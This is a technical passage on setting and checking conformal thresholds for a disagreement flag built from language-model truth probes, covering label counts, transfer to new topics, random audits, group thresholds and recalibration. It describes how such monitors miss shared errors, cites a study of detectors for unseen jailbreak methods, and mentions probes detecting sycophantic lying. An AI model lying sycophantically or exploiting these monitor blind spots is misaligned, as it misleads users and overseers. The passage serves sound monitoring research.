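Suppose 80% of right answers have a disagreement score below 0.3, and the other 20% are disputed, with scores spread evenly between 0.3 and 1. For a 5% false-alarm target, a large random sample of right answers would give a threshold of 0.825. A sample of only the disputed ones would give 0.965, which lowers the true false-alarm rate to 1% but makes the flag miss more errors. If disputed wrong answers have the same spread of scores, the higher threshold catches 5% of them instead of 25%.

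A correctly set threshold can still give a higher false-alarm rate among disputed statements than overall. In this example, a rate of 5% over all right answers means 25% among the disputed ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that a guarantee over all cases may fail badly on the interesting ones. Its remedy is to calibrate on examples selected in the same way as the new cases. If people will use the flag only on statements that have already failed some other test, the labelled statements should have failed that test too.

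The same bias appears when a system has been running for a while. People check the flagged statements, so almost all the new labels are for statements with high scores. Adding the correct statements among them to the threshold labels would raise the threshold each time, and the flag would gradually stop catching errors. Checking a small random sample of unflagged statements as well gives some evidence about misses, but the bias remains unless each label is weighted to account for how likely its statement was to be chosen.

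### How many labels are enough

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* suggests about 1,000 labelled examples for most purposes. With that many examples and a 10% target, the true rate usually falls between 8% and 12%.

Bista and colleagues tested this directly with BERT, a small language model that they had trained to detect phishing and spam. They drew sets of different sizes from a pool of 2,000 legitimate emails, used each set to choose a threshold for a 1% false-alarm target, and measured the results on separate test emails. The table shows averages, with standard deviations after the ± signs.

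| Legitimate emails used | False-alarm rate | Unwanted emails caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% ± 0.6 | 98.8% ± 1.2 |
| 500 | 0.6% ± 0.3 | 99.4% ± 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% ± 0.2 | 99.5% ± 0.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.6% | 99.5% |

The average rate was below the target even with 100 emails, but some sets of 100 gave rates above it. By the formula for 19 right answers, a threshold set from 100 random emails has a 37% chance of a true rate above 1% and a 13% chance of one above 2%. The test probably understates the variation for larger sets, because all the sets came from the same 2,000 emails and the larger ones overlapped heavily. BERT also separated the two kinds of email almost perfectly, so a poor threshold reduced its catches only slightly. The reduction would probably be larger for truth probes on hard questions.

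Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 legitimate examples for a 1% target, which puts only about ten scores above the threshold. With a 5% target, 200 right answers are enough to put about ten scores above it, and the true rate varies by about the same proportion as in the 1% case, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. With 72 right answers, the standard deviation is 2.3 points.

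They also recommend that people review everything until enough examples are available. For truth probes, this would provide labels for all kinds of statements, including those the candidates agree on, so one could set the threshold directly from the right answers among them.

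## Checking the flag on questions unlike the labelled ones

People most need a flag on questions they can't check, but trusted labels come only from questions they can. The conformal rule keeps false alarms at the target rate only if the labelled and new statements could have come from the same pool. A threshold chosen on easy geography questions may flag far too many right answers about chemistry, or miss nearly all the wrong ones.

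### Two ways a good threshold can fail

Suppose five candidates are each wrong on 1% of easy questions, their errors are independent, and a rule flags any answer on which they disagree. The false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%, which meets a 5% target. Now suppose that on harder questions each candidate is wrong 10% of the time, still independently. The same rule flags 41% of answers, although the majority is wrong on only 0.9%. Someone would have to check about 48 flagged answers to find one error.

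Harder questions can also contain a misleading cue. Suppose a popular misconception points to the wrong answer on 30% of them, and every candidate gives that answer, apart from independent slips on 1% of questions. The candidates then agree on the wrong answer as often as they agree on the right answer to an easy question.

| Questions | Reported answers wrong | Answers flagged | False-alarm rate | Errors missed |
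|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.001% | 4.9% | 4.9% | Almost none |
| Harder, independent errors | 0.9% | 41% | 40% | 0.1% |
| Misleading cue on 30% | 30% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 95% |

The flag rate is the same in the first and last rows, so you can't tell from it that 30% of the answers have become wrong. A set of only the early-layer probes from Poulis and colleagues would fail this way on negated sentences.

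Thresholds on the probability gap have the same weakness. In the noise model used earlier, the gap between the highest and lowest of five candidates' scores exceeds 3.86 standard deviations 5% of the time. If the noise doubles on harder questions, the gap exceeds that same threshold about 65% of the time.

### How well probes carry over to new tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was right. They used Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and seven sets of questions on general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and school maths. Probes trained on one general-knowledge set often worked on another, but for most other pairs of sets, the transferred probe did much worse than one trained on the task itself. Training on six sets before testing on the seventh didn't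 solve the problem, and neither did a more complex probe that combined 16 small networks.

Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The title calls this orthogonal, although a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. The failed transfers are stronger evidence than the angles, because Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary angle predicts transfer poorly.

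A small cosine between the directions for two topics is a poor reason to expect a direction from one to fail on the other, and a few labelled statements from the new topic are a better test. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found a direction for each task by averaging the difference between right and wrong answers over 50 labelled questions. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, no two tasks had directions with a cosine above 0.31. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the directions for school science and biology had a cosine below 0.16, yet choosing biology answers with the science direction was 20 percentage points more accurate than using the model's own probabilities. On a test of choosing the most likely ending for a passage, the science direction was 11 points less accurate than those probabilities, and in Llama-3.2-1B it was 27 points less accurate.

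Detectors of wrong answers also differ in how well they transfer to new datasets. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained a linear probe and a newer variant on two question sets and tested them on a third, where both did poorly. *TriLens* (2026) reports a smaller drop for a method that measures how uncertain the model's predictions are at each layer. The method's average AUROC was 0.907 on the dataset used for training and 0.848 on others, while an older probe, SAPLMA, fell from 0.778 to 0.678.

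Probes can do worse on harder questions even when the topic stays the same. Poulis and colleagues varied the number of steps needed to judge a statement, using two Llama and two Gemma models. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes were almost perfect on statements such as "The city of Boston is in the United States", and on statements joining two such facts. They did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on the same task with two cities had an AUROC of about 0.6 on the longer lists. Even a probe trained on the longer lists reached only about 0.75, and most of the decline came as soon as the list had three cities. Similarly, a probe trained on two-step sums scored about 0.65 on three-step ones. Poulis and colleagues concluded that truth directions are reliable mainly when the model only has to recall facts.

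A probe also depends on what its trainers count as true. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested this on 21 models. They relabelled some statements about fictional or invented things as true, retrained the probes, and measured the share of real truths that the original probe accepted and the new one rejected. The median across models stayed below 2% for city locations, 4% for medical uses of drugs and 8% for word definitions.

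The models' own answers were much less stable than the probes. When Dies and colleagues put 100 statements about invented places in the prompt, the median model no longer accepted about half of the city statements it had previously called true. But a change of up to 8% in the probes could still use up a 5% false-alarm allowance if two candidates learned different rules about fiction. The rejected truths were often ambiguous or technical, so the extra disagreements would probably cluster in a few topics.

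### Thresholds tested outside their calibration data

Azizian and colleagues also tested conformal thresholds on unseen tasks. They trained and calibrated a probe on six tasks and tried to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on the seventh. For a flag, this would be a limit on misses, not on false alarms. The ordinary conformal rule accepted 25% of the wrong answers on average, but at least 47% in the worst fifth of the tests. A more cautious version designed for several tasks accepted 9% on average and at least 23% in the worst fifth, but it accepted only 24% of the right answers, compared with 56% for the ordinary rule.

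Physicists have a similar problem when they look for faults in particle detectors. Wang (2026), in *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data*, built a public test from collisions recorded by the ATLAS experiment in 2015 and 2016. The data come in blocks of about a minute, grouped into longer runs. Wang trained a classifier to spot faulty blocks, used earlier runs to set a conformal threshold for 1% false alarms, and measured the false-alarm rate on later runs.

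The false-alarm rate over all 23,328 fault-free test blocks was 1.0%, as intended. But it varied across the eight periods into which Wang had split the test, from 0.1% to 0.7% in six of them to 2.3% and 3.1% in the other two. One run caused most of the excess in the worst period. In one version of the classifier, 79 of that run's 140 fault-free blocks raised an alarm, compared with 26 blocks in the other 29 runs combined. When Wang calibrated on 2015 data and tested on 2016 data, the overall rate rose to 2.5%.

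The choice of score mattered more than the calibration period. Wang's classifier compared each block with the rest of its own run. Simpler methods that compared blocks with a fixed reference from earlier runs had false-alarm rates of 9% to 19%, because normal runs differ so much from one another.

A threshold can also keep false alarms low and still miss new kinds of input. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model produce harmful text. The detectors read the model's activations and raise an alarm when a series of prompts doesn't match any known jailbreak method. The researchers held out one of eleven methods at a time and set the threshold using only the others. The two main detectors raised no false alarms on 1,835 series from known methods, but they detected only 46% and 65%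 of the series that switched to the unseen method. The detection rate had a 0.98 correlation with the new method's distance from the nearest known one.

A similar detector could warn that new questions are unlike the labelled ones. It would probably miss questions that resemble familiar ones but contain a new misleading cue, so it can't replace checking some answers.

### Compare flag rates by topic and difficulty

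The easiest check needs no labels. It compares the share of new statements flagged, grouped by topic and difficulty, with the share flagged among the labelled statements. Difficulty can be the number of facts or steps needed to answer a question, as in Poulis and colleagues' experiments, or the level of the exam the question comes from. With 200 statements in a group and a true flag rate of 5%, the measured rate will usually fall between 2% and 8%, so a rate of 20% is a real difference.

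A high flag rate on a group of questions can mean that the threshold is too low for that group or that the flag is catching many errors. Checking 20 of the flagged answers usually shows which. If all 20 are right, most of the flags are false alarms. If eight are wrong, the flag is catching real errors and the candidate probes perform poorly on that topic.

A rate that stays at 5% on much harder questions is also suspicious. The candidates may be good at those questions, or they may all be following the same cue. The flag rate is the same in both cases, so the unflagged answers in such a group should be among the first to be checked. Questions with no factual answer need separate treatment, because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that true-or-false probes often classify them with high confidence.

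### Audit unflagged answers at random

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had one language model, Qwen3-8B, answer each medical exam question eight times. On MedQA, a standard question set, all eight answers agreed on 746 questions (59% of the total). The unanimous answer was wrong on 100 of these (13.4%), and a disagreement flag would have missed all of those errors.

On a set of expert-level questions, only 29% of the votes were unanimous, and 79.0% of those were wrong. A flag raised on any disagreement would have marked 71% of questions instead of 41%, but the unflagged answers would have been far less reliable. These votes were repeated answers from one model, not truth probes, but probes that read the same model could also share its misconceptions.

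The remedy is to check a random sample of unflagged answers. If the sample has n answers, E of them turn out wrong, and α is the highest acceptable error rate, the relevant probability is

p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ E),

where Bin(n, α) is the number of errors in n answers when each is wrong with probability α. If p is at most 0.05, the audit supports an error rate below α with 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues use the same test to set their own thresholds. It gives these sample sizes:

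| Error rate to rule out | Answers to check if none may be wrong | Answers to check if one may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

A larger audit that allows one error can be a better choice than the smallest audit, which allows none. If the true error rate is 1%, an audit of 59 answers has only a 55% chance of finding no errors and so confirming that the rate is below 5%. An audit of 93 answers that allows one error has a 76% chance of doing so. The auditor should choose the plan in advance, because extending the sample after finding an error lowers the confidence below 95%.

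Discovering a serious problem requires checking fewer answers than ruling one out. On MedQA, checking 20 of the 746 unanimous answers would have uncovered at least one error about 95% of the time. Two or three errors among 20 unflagged answers are a clear sign of failure, since they suggest an error rate of 10% or more.

An audit needs answers that someone can verify, and these are hardest to get for the questions that matter most. Sometimes specialists can settle a question with several hours of work, or a later event will reveal the answer. Otherwise, auditors can use the hardest questions that people can still check. If the error rate among unflagged answers rises from 1% on easy questions to 4% and then 12% on harder ones, there is no reason to expect it to stop rising on questions too hard to check.

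Wang and colleagues also tried to find shared errors by giving the model documents that argued against its unanimous answer. Across three sets of questions, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where it had been wrong, and in 3.3% to 5.5% where it had been right. In a version on MedQA without an instruction to argue the other side, the rates were 12.0% and 3.6%, or about 12 wrong answers and 23 right ones. Checking those 35 answers would find about 12 errors, compared with about five in a random sample of 35, but would miss the other 88.

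This method could help choose extra answers to check, but it shouldn't replace the random sample, which is needed to estimate the error rate. The method would also need testing on truth probes, since *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma) found that adding context to a statement changes the direction along which a model represents the statement's truth.

### Set separate thresholds for groups that differ

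If false alarms are concentrated in one group, that group needs its own threshold. An overall rate can hide the problem. In the ATLAS data, the rate was 1.0% overall but 3.1% in one period. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem limiting the error rate among the answers their system accepted. A single threshold for all MedQA questions, meant to limit errors to 10%, gave an error rate of 15.7%. When they combined the unanimous questions from two medical datasets, they found no usable threshold at any limit they tried, because the datasets had different error rates. Calibrating on MedQA's unanimous questions alone, with a limit of 15%, let the system answer 55% of them, with an observed error rate of 9.0%.

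For a 5% target, each group needs at least 19 labelled right answers of its own. If the 72 right answers in the earlier example are split into three groups of 24, each group's threshold becomes its largest score, and the chance that a given group's true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% rises from 2.1% to 8%. It is therefore better to split only where the flag rates clearly differ, and to choose the groups before looking at the labels that will set their thresholds.

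A separate threshold may also mean the flag is never raised. In the example with 10% error rates, requiring two dissenters out of five gives a false-alarm rate of 7.4%, so the only vote threshold that meets the 5% target is one that never raises the flag. The user can accept more false alarms, switch to a score with finer steps, or have people check every answer in that group. In the group with the misleading cue, a separate threshold does not help, because right and wrong answers have the same disagreement scores.

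When a group of statements has no labels, one can flag the 5% with the highest disagreement scores. But flagging a fixed share can't show that the candidate probes are unreliable on the whole group. Wang's comparison of each ATLAS block with its own run has the same limitation. In one ATLAS run, every event carried an error mark, and comparing blocks within a run can't detect a fault that affects all of it.

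### Recalibrate after every change

A threshold applies only to the model, set of candidates and way of writing the prompt it was chosen for, because changing any of them can change the disagreement scores. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the original versions of two Llama models. After the training that turns these models into chat assistants, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller one.

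Poulis and colleagues found that even putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement changed the truth direction, and that probes trained without the question often did worse when it was present. Retraining the probes doesn't always help, as Jayabahu found by comparing reused probes with new ones.

Changes in the flag's behaviour are easy to spot if someone runs it on the same set of about 1,000 unlabelled statements before and after each update and compares the results statement by statement. A jump from 50 flags to 120 is an obvious failure, but the flag can also fail without the total changing. If it flags 50 statements both times and only 15 of them are the same, it is now responding to something different.

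Recalibrating can reuse trusted labels that did not influence the update, but a new model must process the statements again. The candidates' majority answers may also have changed, so one has to work out again which reported answers are right before ranking their scores. If the kinds of question have changed too, recalibrating requires new labels from recent questions, though not many. In the ATLAS test, thresholds based on only the four most recent runs kept the false-alarm rate close to its 1% target, while thresholds based on the previous year's data let it rise to 2.5%.
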